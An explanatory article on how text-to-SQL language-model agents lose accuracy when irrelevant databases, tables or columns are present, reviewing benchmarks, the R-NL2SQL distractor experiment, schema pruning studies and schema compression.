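# Robustness of text-to-SQL agents to distractor databases and irrelevant schemas

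## What is a text-to-SQL agent, and what is a distractor database?

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from relational databases. It lets people query a database without knowing SQL. Current systems rely on large language models, and many are agents that explore the database, run trial queries and correct themselves before submitting an answer. Researchers mostly test these systems on a database chosen beforehand, but an assistant inside a company may have access to dozens of databases, some of them nearly identical, and must find the right one. A distractor database is one that is available to the system but not needed for the question. A system is robust to distractors to the degree that it stays accurate when they are present.

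### A small database

A relational database stores its data in tables. Each row of a table describes one item and each column one property of those items. Take an invented database, `town_library`, with a table `members`:

| member_id | name | district |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | North |
| 2 | Ben | South |
| 3 | Cleo | North |

and a table `loans`:

| loan_id | member_id | title | loan_date |
|---|---|---|---|
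| 101 | 1 | Emma | 2024-03-02 |
| 102 | 2 | Dracula | 2024-05-11 |
| 103 | 3 | Ulysses | 2024-05-20 |
| 104 | 1 | Middlemarch | 2023-11-30 |
| 105 | 3 | Persuasion | 2024-09-14 |

In `members`, the column `member_id` is a primary key, meaning that each value identifies exactly one row. In `loans`, the same column is a foreign key that points to a row in `members`, so the library does not have to repeat Ada's name and district every time she borrows a book. The schema describes the tables, their columns and the links between tables, but not the contents. Someone who has seen only the schema knows that members have a district, but not whether the entries read "North" or "N".

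Now suppose a user asks, "How many loans did town library members from the North district take out in 2024?" The members' districts are in one table and the loan dates are in the other, so the query has to join the tables by matching each loan to the member whose key it contains.

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM loans AS l
JOIN members AS m ON l.member_id = m.member_id
WHERE m.district = 'North'
  AND l.loan_date BETWEEN '2024-01-01' AND '2024-12-31';
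```

The `WHERE` lines keep only the matched rows with the right district and year, and `COUNT(*)` counts them. The answer is 3, from one loan by Ada and two by Cleo.

### From a single pass to a loop

The older way to automate this is a single pass, in which the system takes the question and the schema and writes a query without ever accessing the data. *LLM NL2SQL Robustness* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the single-pass setting into two stages. In the first, called schema linking, the system chooses the tables and columns that the question needs, which here means keeping `district` and `loan_date` and dropping `title`. In the second, the model writes the query from what is left.

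A single wrong join, value or aggregation often makes the whole query wrong, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) points out, and a single-pass system has no way to recover. If the library's staff had typed "N" for North, the query above would return 0, and a single-pass system would submit the query without having seen that result.

A text-to-SQL agent is a language model that inspects databases through tools over several steps and then submits a SQL query or its result. On the library question, it would list the tables, look at the columns of `members` and `loans`, and perhaps print a few rows to see how the districts are spelled. It would then run a query and read the result or error message. If something looked wrong, it would revise the query and run it again before submitting. *AgentSM* (2026) divides this work into data exploration, query generation and execution, and response validation, and its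 agent can return to exploration after an error. Some agents, such as the one in *FlexSQL* (2026), can revise their plan and their assumptions about the schema as well as their code.

The usual pattern for the loop is *ReAct*, by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). At step t the agent has a context c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), which records its past actions a and the observations o it has received. From this context the model produces either another action or a "thought", which is reasoning in plain language. A thought doesn't change the environment, but the agent appends it to the context, where it can guide later steps. Everything the agent reads also stays in the context, useful or not, until the context overflows. Yao and colleagues first tested the pattern on question answering with a simple Wikipedia search tool. They reviewed a sample of failures by hand and found that 23% came from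 searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. The test used a 2022 model and Wikipedia rather than a database, but the weakness is relevant to any agent that may open the wrong source first.

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Spider-Agent, a ReAct-style agent for databases, and shows some of its runs. In one, on a collection of patent data, the agent lists the files in its folder, reads the instructions, and fetches the table names and then the columns of the publications table. Its first query fails because it applies a date function to a column of integers. The agent infers from the error message that the dates are integers in year-month-day form, and rewrites the query with a function that can parse them. The same error occurs again ten steps later. The agent finally saves a results file and declares the task finished. Successful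 runs took nine steps on average, within a limit of 30.

### The benchmarks and their score

Research in this field often uses three datasets. For *Spider*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had eleven students write 10,181 questions with matching SQL over 200 databases, and put different databases in the training and test sets so that a model could not succeed by memorising queries. BIRD, from *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023), has 12,751 question–query pairs over 95 databases, which total 33.4 gigabytes and are much larger and messier than Spider's. Spider 2.0 has 632 tasks drawn from business use, on databases that average more than 740 columns. It also has two simpler versions, Spider 2.0-lite and Spider 2.0-snow, with 547 tasks each, in which the output must be a SQL query.

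Spider 2.0-lite allows a rough comparison between single-pass methods and agents that work in a loop. With GPT-4o, the best single-pass method that Lei and colleagues tried got 5.68% of the questions right, and Spider-Agent, which uses a loop, got 13.16%. GPT-4o is now an old model and both scores are poor, but the gap is still informative because the loop more than doubled the same model's score.

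These percentages are execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the submitted query returns the same result as the reference query. For N questions, with Vₙ the result of the reference query for question n and Wₙ the result of the submitted one,

EX = (1/N) · Σₙ 1(Vₙ = Wₙ),

where 1(·) is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they do not. The measure looks only at results, so a differently worded query gets full credit. By the same token a wrong query can pass by luck, as Yu and colleagues warned, for instance when both queries return an empty value.

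It also inherits every mistake in the reference answers, which are common. Jin, Choi and colleagues found annotation errors, from wrong reference queries to ambiguous questions, in 52.8% of the BIRD examples and 66.1% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples they analysed. When they corrected BIRD and rescored five leading open-source methods, the results changed by between −3% and +31% in relative terms. Absolute scores on these datasets may therefore be unreliable.

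In all three benchmarks, the system normally knows from the start which database the question belongs to. Yu and colleagues let each model choose columns only from that database, not from the whole collection. Li and colleagues define the task with one given database as an input. Tu and colleagues note that Spider 2.0 specifies the database for each question and keeps it fixed throughout the evaluation. The records of *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, a 2026 extension with AI functions inside the SQL, still have a field for the database's name.

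This simplification was reasonable because writing correct SQL was hard enough in 2018, when the best model on Spider matched 12.4% of the reference queries on unseen databases. But a high score on any of the three is weak evidence that a system would have found the database by itself.

### Adding databases that the question does not need

Tu and colleagues write the task as a function, here with e for the documentation:

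s = f(q, D, e)

The system f takes a question q, a database D (strictly, its schema) and any accompanying documentation e, such as a note on what the column names mean, and returns a SQL query s. To study distractors, replace the single D by a set:

s = f(q, {D*, D₁, …, D_k}, e)

D* is the target database, meaning the question was written for it and the reference answer comes from it. The other k are distractor databases, which the agent can see or query but does not need to answer the question. The agent is not told which database is the target.

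Robustness is the change in execution accuracy when only the set of available databases changes. We measure it as A_k − A₀, where A₀ is the accuracy with the target database alone and A_k is the accuracy with k distractors added. The questions, documentation, model, tools and step limit stay fixed. An agent that correctly answers 62 of 100 questions with the target alone and 57 with five distractors has lost five percentage points. An agent that answers 40 in both cases is less accurate but more robust by this measure. Tu and colleagues found that adding databases lowers accuracy, and that the size of the loss depends on which databases are added.

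Using the difference A_k − A₀ reduces the effect of faulty reference answers. If the reference for a question is wrong, a sound answer fails with or without distractors, so the question usually adds nothing to the difference. Bad references are thus more likely to hide part of a real loss than to produce a false one. A few answers will also flip for reasons unrelated to the extra databases, because agents do not behave the same way on every run. Tu and colleagues saw outputs vary even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

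Back to the library. Give the agent two more databases. `river_gauges` holds water levels from measuring stations, in tables named `stations` and `readings`. It is a random distractor, drawn without regard to its likeness to the target. `college_library` belongs to a college across town and also has tables `members` and `loans`, with the same columns as before. It is a similar distractor, chosen because its name, schema or subject resembles the target's. The query printed above, run without changing a letter, gives this:

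| Database | Role | Outcome of the query |
|---|---|---|
| `town_library` | target | 3 |
| `river_gauges` | random distractor | error: no such table: loans |
| `college_library` | similar distractor | 5 |

The error from `river_gauges` is helpful because it prompts the agent to look elsewhere, which is the purpose of the loop. The 5 from `college_library` is a correct count of the wrong people's loans, and nothing in the output shows the mistake. Spider-Agent's instructions tell the model that an empty results file means an incorrect query. That check is sensible, but the 5 would pass it. Only the words "town library" in the question rule it out. If the user had written "library members" instead, either database could have answered, and the question would be at fault, not the agent. A fair test has to exclude such cases. If the college's count had happened to be 3, execution accuracy would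 have marked the answer correct.

Such look-alikes are fairly common in the benchmarks themselves. Spider has several databases on flights. The SQLite databases that Tu and colleagues took from Spider 2.0-lite include `E_commerce` and `Brazilian_E_Commerce`, as well as `Pagila` and `sqlite-sakila`, two versions of the same sample database for a DVD rental shop.

Database routing means choosing, from many databases, the one or ones that can answer a question. In *DBCopilot* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2023), routing is a separate step in which a small model picks the database and tables before a large model writes the SQL. The candidate catalogue is the full list of databases an agent may choose from, which has three entries in the library example. A router that ranks the catalogue can be scored by recall@k, the share of questions for which the target is among the k highest-ranked candidates.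 Here k is the length of the shortlist, not the number of distractors. Many agents have no separate router but still route whenever they decide which database to open.

### Irrelevant tables are a different problem

*MARS-SQL* (2025) uses "distractor" more narrowly, to mean irrelevant tables and columns inside one large database. Far more research exists on these than on irrelevant databases. The two kinds of distractor are easy to confuse, but they cause different errors.

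Suppose `town_library` also has a table `room_bookings` with a `member_id` column, and that Ada has booked a room twice and Cleo never has. The question does not need this table. A model that joins it anyway will count Ada's loan twice and drop both of Cleo's, returning 2 instead of 3. *EvoSchema* (2026) reports that models trained with only relevant tables in the input tended to join every table they were given, needed or not. This error produces a wrong query in the right database, whereas the error with `college_library` is to run a query with the correct joins, filter and count in the wrong database.

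Schema linking helps with the extra table but may not help with the extra database. The linker in *DualSQL* (2026), for example, receives the complete schema of one database and returns the relevant part. If it receives the extra database, `college_library`, it will still select `district` and `loan_date`.

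## What happens when random or similar databases are added?

An agent's accuracy falls when its environment contains databases that the question does not need, and it falls further when those databases resemble the target. The direct evidence for this is a single experiment by Tu and colleagues at Oracle AI, published in March 2026. It takes up one short paragraph and one chart in a study that is mostly about how people word their questions. Because the evidence is so limited, the details of the experiment's design matter.

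### The tasks and the agent

The experiment is part of R-NL2SQL, a benchmark that Tu and colleagues built to measure robustness ("NL2SQL" is another name for text-to-SQL). The benchmark contains about ten perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input that should not change the correct answer, such as a typo in the question. It measures how far execution accuracy drops under these changes. Adding databases is also a perturbation, though it leaves the question itself unchanged.

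The main models Tu and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, both in single-pass systems and as agents. They added extra databases only for the agents, using the 135 Spider 2.0-lite tasks that run on SQLite. The other 412 tasks run on cloud services. SQLite keeps each database in an ordinary file, so adding a distractor can be as simple as copying a file. The 135 tasks cover 30 databases, an average of 4.5 tasks per database. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which traces the origins of Spider 2.0's data, describes these local files as Kaggle datasets, textbook examples and vendors' samples.

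The agent was Spider-Agent, which can run shell commands, create and edit files, and execute SQL. Lei and colleagues instruct it to begin by listing the files in its starting folder, which they say "contains all the data needed for your tasks". They do not warn it that some of the files may be irrelevant. In the sample runs they print, the agent queries a local database by giving its file path. If Tu and colleagues kept this arrangement, a distractor appears as one more file name in the first listing, and the agent picks a database again every time it runs a query.

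Tu and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to 0, whereas the original Spider-Agent used 1.0, and averaged five runs. Averaging evens out variation between runs but does not reduce the uncertainty from having only 135 questions, each worth 0.74 percentage points.

They also tested GPT-4.1, an older model, and attributed its low accuracy as an agent to weaker agentic abilities. Such a model is poorly suited to a distractor test because it gives few correct answers that distractors could turn into wrong ones.

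### Choosing the extra databases

For each question, Tu and colleagues added one, two or five databases alongside the target. In the random condition they drew these without regard to the target. In the high-similarity condition they first listed, for each of the 30 databases, the five others whose names were closest in meaning, and took the extra databases from that list. Language models judged the closeness. Six of the lists look like this:

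| Target | Five most similar databases |
|---|---|
| `Pagila` | `sqlite-sakila`, `chinook`, `Db-IMDB`, `imdb_movies`, `northwind` |
| `E_commerce` | `Brazilian_E_Commerce`, `electronic_sales`, `bank_sales_trading`, `northwind`, `AdventureWorks` |
| `EU_soccer` | `IPL`, `Baseball`, `f1`, `WWE`, `BowlingLeague` |
| `music` | `chinook`, `imdb_movies`, `Db-IMDB`, `EntertainmentAgency`, `Pagila` |
| `stacking` | `modern_data`, `log`, `complex_oracle`, `delivery_center`, `school_scheduling` |
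| `California_Traffic_Collision` | `city_legislation`, `f1`, `Airlines`, `delivery_center`, `EU_soccer` |

With 30 databases to choose from, the quality of the matches varies a lot. `sqlite-sakila` is a near-copy of `Pagila`, so it is about as confusing a distractor as one could find. The databases most similar to `EU_soccer` are all about sport, but a cricket or wrestling database has no plausible answer to a question about football goals. `California_Traffic_Collision` has no close match in the collection, so its "similar" databases include Formula 1 and European football.

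This makes the high-similarity condition a fairly mild test. Many of the 30 targets have no near-copy, so if near-copies cause most of the drop in performance, an average over all targets understates the effect of having one.

Microsoft's well-known sample databases `northwind` and `AdventureWorks` each appear on 12 of the 30 lists, including those for `school_scheduling` and `oracle_sql`, where they look like filler. Part of the result therefore depends on how distracting these two databases are.

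The lists reflect both how the names sound and what language models have learned about the contents of famous databases. For example, `chinook` comes first on the list for `music`, although the word doesn't suggest music. Chinook is a popular sample database for a digital music shop, which the judging models had evidently learned. The same goes for `Pagila` and `sqlite-sakila`. When a name was uninformative, the judging models had little information to use. They put `log`, `stacking` and `modern_data` on one another's lists, apparently because all three sound vaguely technical.

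The random condition isn't free of similar databases. Suppose the random ones came from the other 29 in the collection, as seems likely. The chance that k of them include at least one of the target's five listed neighbours is

1 − C(24, k) / C(29, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That gives 17% for one added database, 32% for two and 64% for five. So most of the random sets of five contain something from the similar list. They contain fewer than one such database on average, though, against five in the high-similarity condition, and the two conditions remain quite different. The overlap probably makes the measured gap between them a little smaller than it should be.

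### The result

Tu and colleagues report that adding databases lowered execution accuracy for two models, and that adding similar ones lowered it more. They give the accuracies only in a chart. For the drops, they refer readers to a table that instead lists the similar databases, so their text makes clear the direction of the effect but not its size.

The random and high-similarity conditions add the same number of databases, so the file listing is equally long in both and the agent has equally many places to look. The additional loss in the high-similarity condition must therefore come from which databases were added. Similarity is the obvious explanation, but the similar distractors could also differ from the random ones in other ways, such as schema size, since `northwind` and `AdventureWorks` appear so often on the lists.

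Some of the additional loss may come from ambiguous questions rather than agent errors. Lei and colleagues had their annotators make the questions in Spider 2.0-lite unambiguous, but the annotators wrote each question for a particular database. A question about film rentals may be clear when `Pagila` is the only database but ambiguous when `sqlite-sakila` is added, because it fits both equally well.

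The effect of the number of added databases is harder to interpret than the effect of their type. Tests with one, two and five additions are too few to show whether the loss levels off or keeps growing in a folder with 50 databases. In the high-similarity condition, the number of databases is also confounded with how similar they are. Tu and colleagues don't specify how they picked one or two databases from a list of five. If they picked at random, the closest match was present for 20% of questions with one addition, 40% with two and 100% with five, and accuracy could fall just because the closest match was present more often. If they added the closest first, each further database was a weaker distractor than the one before, which would make the curve look flatter.

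The experiment's biggest omission is a record of what the agents did. Tu and colleagues provide no traces of the runs and no count of how often agents submitted an answer from a distractor. A wrong answer may mean that the agent queried the wrong database, found the right one after a long search and ran out of steps, or wrote a bad join that it would have written without the distractors. Tu and colleagues therefore haven't tested the natural explanation that similar databases mislead agents about where to look.

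Traces of an agent's tool calls can show why a run failed, which the final score alone cannot. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (November 2026) examines what an agent's tools contribute on Spider 2.0-lite and follows some runs call by call. In one comparison, the agent could learn the real table names only through a tool that translates requests into SQL. That tool follows only one link between tables, so it never returned the table of states. The agent then queried the database's catalogue instead, which ended the run. With a different tool, one lookup returned every table and column the agent needed, and it wrote the join itself. Reading a few dozen distractor runs in the same way would show whether agents open the wrong file and whether they notice.

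### Extra databases compared with typos and rewording

The other perturbations in R-NL2SQL provide a rough comparison. The typo perturbation corrupts individual characters, so the question about the town library's loans might begin "How mnay laons did twon library members". The tense perturbation might change "did … take out" to "do … take out". For the translation perturbation, Tu and colleagues had a language model translate the question into Mandarin Chinese and then back into English, keeping the literal sense of the Chinese phrasing.

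The models held up well under several of the perturbations. The notable drops came from character-level noise, such as typos, and from linguistic variation, which changes the words or grammar but keeps the meaning, as with changes of tense or back-translation. Character-level noise did more harm to single-pass systems, while linguistic variation did more harm to agents. A plausible reason is that an agent can recover from a typo by looking up how a name is spelled in the data, but rewording can lead it to misread what the user wants, which no lookup will correct.

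The effect of the extra databases is hard to place on this scale. Tu and colleagues summarise their findings in terms of noise and wording, and their abstract doesn't mention added databases. The drop may have been smaller, or they may have trusted the result less because it came from only two models. They give no figure that would show which explanation is right.

The drops also measure different things. The back-translation prompt tells the model to note any nuances "lost or gained", which implies that the question's meaning may change. If it does, the reference answer may no longer fit, and then even a good agent will fail. Adding databases doesn't change the question. The problem of added databases is also harder to fix in practice, since a user can retype a garbled question but usually can't control how many databases the company keeps.

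*When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (2026) also supports the finding about wording. It covers ten language models, tested on 1,530 mathematics problems and multi-step factual questions and about 11,150 altered versions of them. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer more often than formatting and reordering did, by 19.69 percentage points on average after matching for severity. The difference was in the same direction in 64 of the 68 combinations tested.

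In text-to-SQL, *SQLStructEval* (2026) compares how rewording the question and reordering the schema's tables or columns affect the structure of the SQL that a model most often produces. For GPT-5-mini, at least one paraphrase changed that structure for 180 of 200 questions. For every model tested, reordering the schema preserved the structure more often than paraphrasing did. A query with a different structure can still be correct, so these results are evidence about consistency more than accuracy.

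Shuffling only reorders the tables and columns, so this result doesn't show that schemas have little effect on models. With an extra database, the model can also query the wrong database and return a wrong answer. If the two databases are similar, a sensible query will run on the wrong one without errors.

### Later work

Tu and colleagues have released only one version of their paper, dated 17 March 2026. Nobody appears to have replicated the study or repeated the test on models from the second half of 2026. Because GPT-4.1 and its successors differed so much in the study, the size of the effect could be quite different by now.

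The agent is also dated. Lei and colleagues maintain a leaderboard for Spider 2.0-snow, the version hosted entirely on Snowflake, where the best entry that uses Spider-Agent scores 31.08% and the leading system scores 90.31%. Those entries use different models, so the gap isn't due to the agent framework alone, but it shows how far a basic agent loop is from the best available system. Added databases may hurt a better system less if it checks which database it is in before answering, but it also has more correct answers to lose. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

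Researchers have kept using the 135 SQLite tasks, but with the database chosen in advance. *HybridResearcher* (2026) puts the schema in the prompt and lets the agent read data only through a tool that queries the question's database, so the agent cannot open the wrong one. This works well for applications in which the user has already picked a database, say from a menu, but it doesn't help when the agent has to pick.

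*DSABench* (2026) comes closest to the missing follow-up. Its 815 tasks require agents to find the sources they need in a catalogue of many databases. But it doesn't add distractors to tasks with known scores, so it doesn't provide the before-and-after comparison that Tu and colleagues made.

All of this work uses public data, which the models may have seen in training. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* includes a control for this on the SQLite databases, with tables and columns renamed so that memorised names don't help, though the stored values may still be familiar. *DSABench* also warns that its schemas may be familiar. Familiarity probably makes distractor tests too easy. A model trained on tutorials that use Sakila and Northwind may be able to identify each database from its file name alone, but it would not have that advantage with a company's `crm_prod_2` and `crm_prod_2_old`.

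## Does accuracy fall as the number of irrelevant tables and databases grows?

Accuracy usually falls as irrelevant tables and databases are added, but the size of the loss depends on the model and on how it receives the schemas. Tu and colleagues added at most five databases, so the evidence on larger numbers comes from other experiments, most of which were designed for other purposes.

An irrelevant schema can reach a model in two ways. The system can paste every schema into the prompt, or it can leave the schemas in the environment, where an agent fetches the ones it selects. The difference is trivial for the three databases in the library example. With 300 tables, pasting takes tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and providers charge for), while with fetching the irrelevant tables may add only a few lines to a list of databases.

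### Everything in the prompt

The simplest test pads the prompt with tables from unrelated databases. In *SQLong*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did this with questions from Spider and BIRD. For each question, they drew random tables from other databases, leaving out any whose name clashed with a table in the target database. They included each table's column definitions and three sample rows, and shuffled the added tables in with the target's own. They kept adding tables until the prompt reached a set length, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

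They tested small models after further training on text-to-SQL, once with ordinary examples and once with padded examples mixed in. For Llama 3.1 8B on Spider's test questions, their scores and reported gains work out as follows:

| Prompt | Average number of tables | Ordinary training | Padded examples included |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 5 | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| 8,000 tokens | 48 | 69.9% | 77.1% |
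| 24,000 tokens | 141 | 59.0% | 72.3% |

The model with ordinary training lost 21 points as the number of tables grew from 5 to 141, while the one trained on padded examples lost fewer than 10. So more than half of the loss came from a lack of training on long prompts. This training also mattered more than model size, since the 8B model trained on padded examples beat the 70B model of the same family on 41 of the 45 padded test sets.

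A stronger model did not lose accuracy in a similar test. In *Is Long Context All You Need?*, Chung, Kakkar and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro either the tables of the target database or the tables of every database in the test set. On BIRD, including every database added about 68 irrelevant tables and raised the average number of tokens per question from 7,381 to 72,620. Accuracy was 62.3% with only the target database and 62.6% with all of them, a difference well within the variation between runs.

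This result is probably too favourable, because the prompts also included BIRD's hints, which can name columns in the target database. In one example from Chung and colleagues, the hint for a question about schools in Los Angeles contains the column names `Free Meal Count (K-12)` and `Enrollment (K-12)`. A model given these names can find the right tables among 75 fairly easily. Few users would type such a hint, and those who could would already know which database to use.

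### Fetching schemas on request

Jehle, Purucker and Hutter (2025), in *Agentic NL2SQL to Reduce Computational Costs*, compared the two modes directly. They wrote 100 questions about five real databases with 42 tables in total, covering Formula 1, clinical trials, Stack Exchange, the retailer H&M and the classified-ads site Avito. They then added 18 invented databases on subjects such as sports, politics and geography, raising the total to 159 tables and then to 319. They tested only GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

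In the direct mode, the prompt contained every schema. In the other, the model worked as an agent, which Jehle and colleagues call the Datalake Agent, and started with no schema at all. It had four commands. On a question such as "How many users does Avito have?", it would use them roughly like this:

1. `GetDBDescription` returns short summaries of the available databases, from which the agent picks Avito.
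2. `GetTables` lists the tables in that database.
3. `GetColumns` returns the names and types of a table's columns.
4. `DBQueryFinalSQL` submits the finished query, which the system runs.

The agent can return to a higher level at any point, for instance from a table's columns to the list of databases if its first choice looks wrong.

The direct prompt was more accurate than the agent with 42 tables. Both methods became less accurate as tables were added, but the direct prompt's accuracy fell faster, and the agent was more accurate in the larger settings. The gap was widest on questions that needed several tables. Jehle and colleagues describe these trends without stating the percentages. The crossover is plausible, but they tested only one weak model on 100 questions, so the number of tables at which it occurs is unlikely to hold for other models.

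As the number of tables grew from 42 to 319, the agent's average token use rose from 3,670 to 4,264 per question, while the direct prompt's rose from 7,407 to 34,602. Each additional table therefore added about two tokens per question for the agent and about 98 for the direct prompt. Jehle and colleagues estimate that the difference between the two methods would cost over $450 per 1,000 questions at the prices of OpenAI's o1, a much more expensive model.

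The agent's accuracy also fell with only 594 extra tokens, so prompt length is very unlikely to be the reason. The agent did have more databases to choose from, and it could have trouble recovering from a wrong choice. When it failed to find the right tables, it sometimes requested the same information over and over. A repeated answer adds nothing new to the agent's context, so the same request remains a likely next step. Jehle and colleagues tried to stop the repetition and steer the model towards other information, but neither worked, so they forced it to submit a query after ten repeated requests. They don't report how often these loops occurred in each setting, so we can't tell whether they explain the decline.

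The added databases were also weak distractors because they had schemas but no rows. If `college_library` were empty, the query from the library example would return 0 instead of 5. An agent that can run trial queries would then have reason to try another database, and a query on the wrong database would be very unlikely to return the right answer by chance. The Datalake Agent has no command for looking at rows before it submits, so the empty tables probably gave it little help during a run. They would make the test much too easy for an agent like Spider-Agent. The questions are also easy to match to a database, because nearly all of the printed ones name their source or its subject.

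### The dispute over pruning

The usual way to remove irrelevant schema from a prompt is to keep only the tables and columns that schema linking selects. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether this helps.

Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *The Death of Schema Linking?*, argued that strong models no longer needed schema linking. In their first experiment, they kept every column that the correct query required and varied the share of irrelevant ones, borrowing columns from other databases when the target database had too few. Accuracy rose as the share of irrelevant columns fell, but the best models gained the least. Removing every irrelevant column would therefore still help a little.

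Their second experiment used real pruning, which makes mistakes. With BIRD's full schemas, about 95% of the columns in the prompt were irrelevant to the question. The most aggressive method cut that share to 10%, but for 23% of the questions it also removed at least one column the query needed. Adding this method to a pipeline built on Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 55.8%. The percentages imply a sample of 147 questions, so the drop is only seven questions, which is thin evidence for the size of the effect. The mechanism is still convincing, because a model that can ignore extra columns has no way to use one that is missing from the prompt.

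Chung and colleagues also found that missing tables did far more harm than irrelevant ones. When they replaced the full set of tables, 68 of which were irrelevant, with the seven that best matched the question, Gemini's accuracy on BIRD fell from 62.6% to 54.7%, because the seven included only 82% of the tables needed.

Later results on BIRD are mixed. *Rethinking Schema Linking* (2025) reports better accuracy with a pruned schema than with the full one. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that no pruning set-up significantly improved accuracy, and that one based on matching words lowered the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 4.24 points. BIRD may be a poor test of whether pruning helps. In the second study, the same word-matching method shortened another model's average input only from 421 tokens to 355, which is unlikely to improve accuracy much.

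In *A Comparative Evaluation of Schema Subsetting*, Luoma and Kumar (2026) tested seven published pruning methods and their own prototype, SKALPEL, on schemas ranging from under 100 columns to nearly 100,000. Because few benchmark questions concern very large schemas, they also built BigBird, in which a language model adds thousands of columns, in new tables, to BIRD's development databases. The new tables fit the subject of each database but must not duplicate its contents, so that the reference answers stay valid.

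Each system wrote its query in a single pass. The table gives execution accuracy for two groups of models when they were given the full schema, the schema pruned by whichever method did best, or only the columns that the reference query uses. The flagship models are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the economy models are cheaper ones from the same two companies.

| Columns in schema | Flagship: full | Flagship: best pruning | Flagship: needed only | Economy: full | Economy: best pruning | Economy: needed only |
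|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 100 | 58% | 56% | 64% | 51% | 50% | 59% |
| 100–999 | 49% | 48% | 53% | 41% | 41% | 50% |
| 1,000–2,499 | 40% | 39% | 48% | 19% | 29% | 42% |
| 2,500–49,999 | 37% | 36% | 45% | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| 50,000–99,999 | 38% | 31% | 66% | 4% | 27% | 62% |

Comparing results within a size group is safer than comparing across groups, because each group contains different questions. The questions on the largest schemas are evidently not the hardest, since models that received only the needed columns scored highest on them. The results within each group largely reconcile the two sides. Flagship models did better with the full schema than with any pruning method, at every size. Pruning didn't help economy models on schemas with fewer than 1,000 columns, but it helped them considerably on larger ones. The open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, followed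 much the same pattern as the economy models.

"Best pruning" is a generous measure because the best method is chosen after the results are known. RSL-SQL, one of the methods that often scored highest, also failed to process some of the larger schemas, and Luoma and Kumar left those schemas out of its score.

On schemas of up to 50,000 columns, the flagship models still scored four to eight points lower with the full schema than with only the needed columns. On larger schemas, they scored 28 points lower. These gaps overstate the harm from irrelevant columns, because a list of exactly the right columns gives away part of the answer. But a pruning method could still improve accuracy if it rarely dropped anything important. On the largest schemas, the best published method, DIN-SQL, kept everything the query needed for only 34% of questions. SKALPEL did so for 96%, but only by keeping two-thirds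 of the schema.

Newer pruning methods may do better. On the larger schemas in Spider 2.0-Snow (at least 506 fields), *EviLink* (2026) kept every needed field for 148 of 168 questions, compared with 124 for RSL-SQL. Pruning this well might help flagship models, although keeping more of the needed fields doesn't guarantee a correct query.

Pruning often uses more tokens than it saves, because many methods have a language model read the schema in order to shorten it. CHESS, which examines each column separately, used between 263 and 537 times as many tokens as Luoma and Kumar needed to paste in the full schema, and RSL-SQL used 4 to 27 times as many. DIN-SQL saved 19% and 27% in the two largest size groups. SKALPEL, which searches stored descriptions of the tables instead of reading the schema afresh, saved between 46% on medium schemas and 90% on the largest. With a flagship model on a small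 database, CHESS also gives worse answers than the full schema does.

### Schemas that do not fit

Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. When a schema exceeds it, the provider may reject the request, or the system may cut the schema short and remove tables the question needs. Even a model that is good at ignoring irrelevant tables would then fail. On a chart of accuracy against the number of tables, this failure would look like distraction, although the cause is missing information. Exceeding the context window probably explains why the open-weight models Luoma and Kumar tested scored 0% with the full schema in the largest size group.

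In *Database Context Compression for Text-to-SQL on Real-World Large Databases*, Liu, Liao and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 all scored 0% on the 23 Spider 2.0-Snow databases with at least 10,000 columns. The schemas and descriptions of these databases averaged 2.6 million tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute the scores to the schema not fitting, but don't say whether the models received a truncated version or nothing.

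Their remedy, DBCC, rewrites the schema more compactly without dropping any table or column. Much of the bulk is repetition. A company that starts a new sales table every month soon has dozens with identical columns, and DBCC describes those columns once for the whole family. It can do the same for a group of columns, such as creation and update times, that recurs in otherwise different tables. If w columns appear together in s tables, the ordinary schema lists s·w entries. Defining the group once and referring to it from each table takes w + s, so the gain is

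gain = s·w − (s + w).

For three columns that recur in 30 tables, the number of entries falls from 90 to 33. DBCC also reduces column descriptions to keywords and extracts only the parts of the documentation relevant to the question.

Together, these steps cut the average input for the 23 largest databases from 2.6 million tokens to 34,700, and DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 0% to 11.6%. Merging the families of identical tables alone raised accuracy to 11.6%. DeepSeek also identified every table and column it needed in 56.5% of cases, up from none. That figure may represent only 13 of 23 cases, since all of DeepSeek's scores on this measure for the largest databases are multiples of 1/23. Even so, DeepSeek found the right tables and columns far more often than it answered correctly, so the size of the schema is not its only problem.

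### Telling count, length and access apart

When a system pastes schemas into the prompt, every added table also makes the prompt longer, so most of these experiments can't separate the effect of more tables from the effect of a longer prompt. The best exception is Liu and colleagues' middle group, databases with 1,000 to 10,000 columns. Merging identical tables in the prompt cut the average input from 166,000 to 29,900 tokens and raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 9.4% to 17.2%, although the databases contained as many tables as before. So length, or at least repetition, lowers accuracy even when the number of tables stays the same. Some of the gain may have come from shortening prompts that had exceeded DeepSeek's window of about 128,000 tokens. But Claude Opus 4.7, which accepts longer prompts, improved by a similar amount with the full method, from 12.6% to 20.7%.

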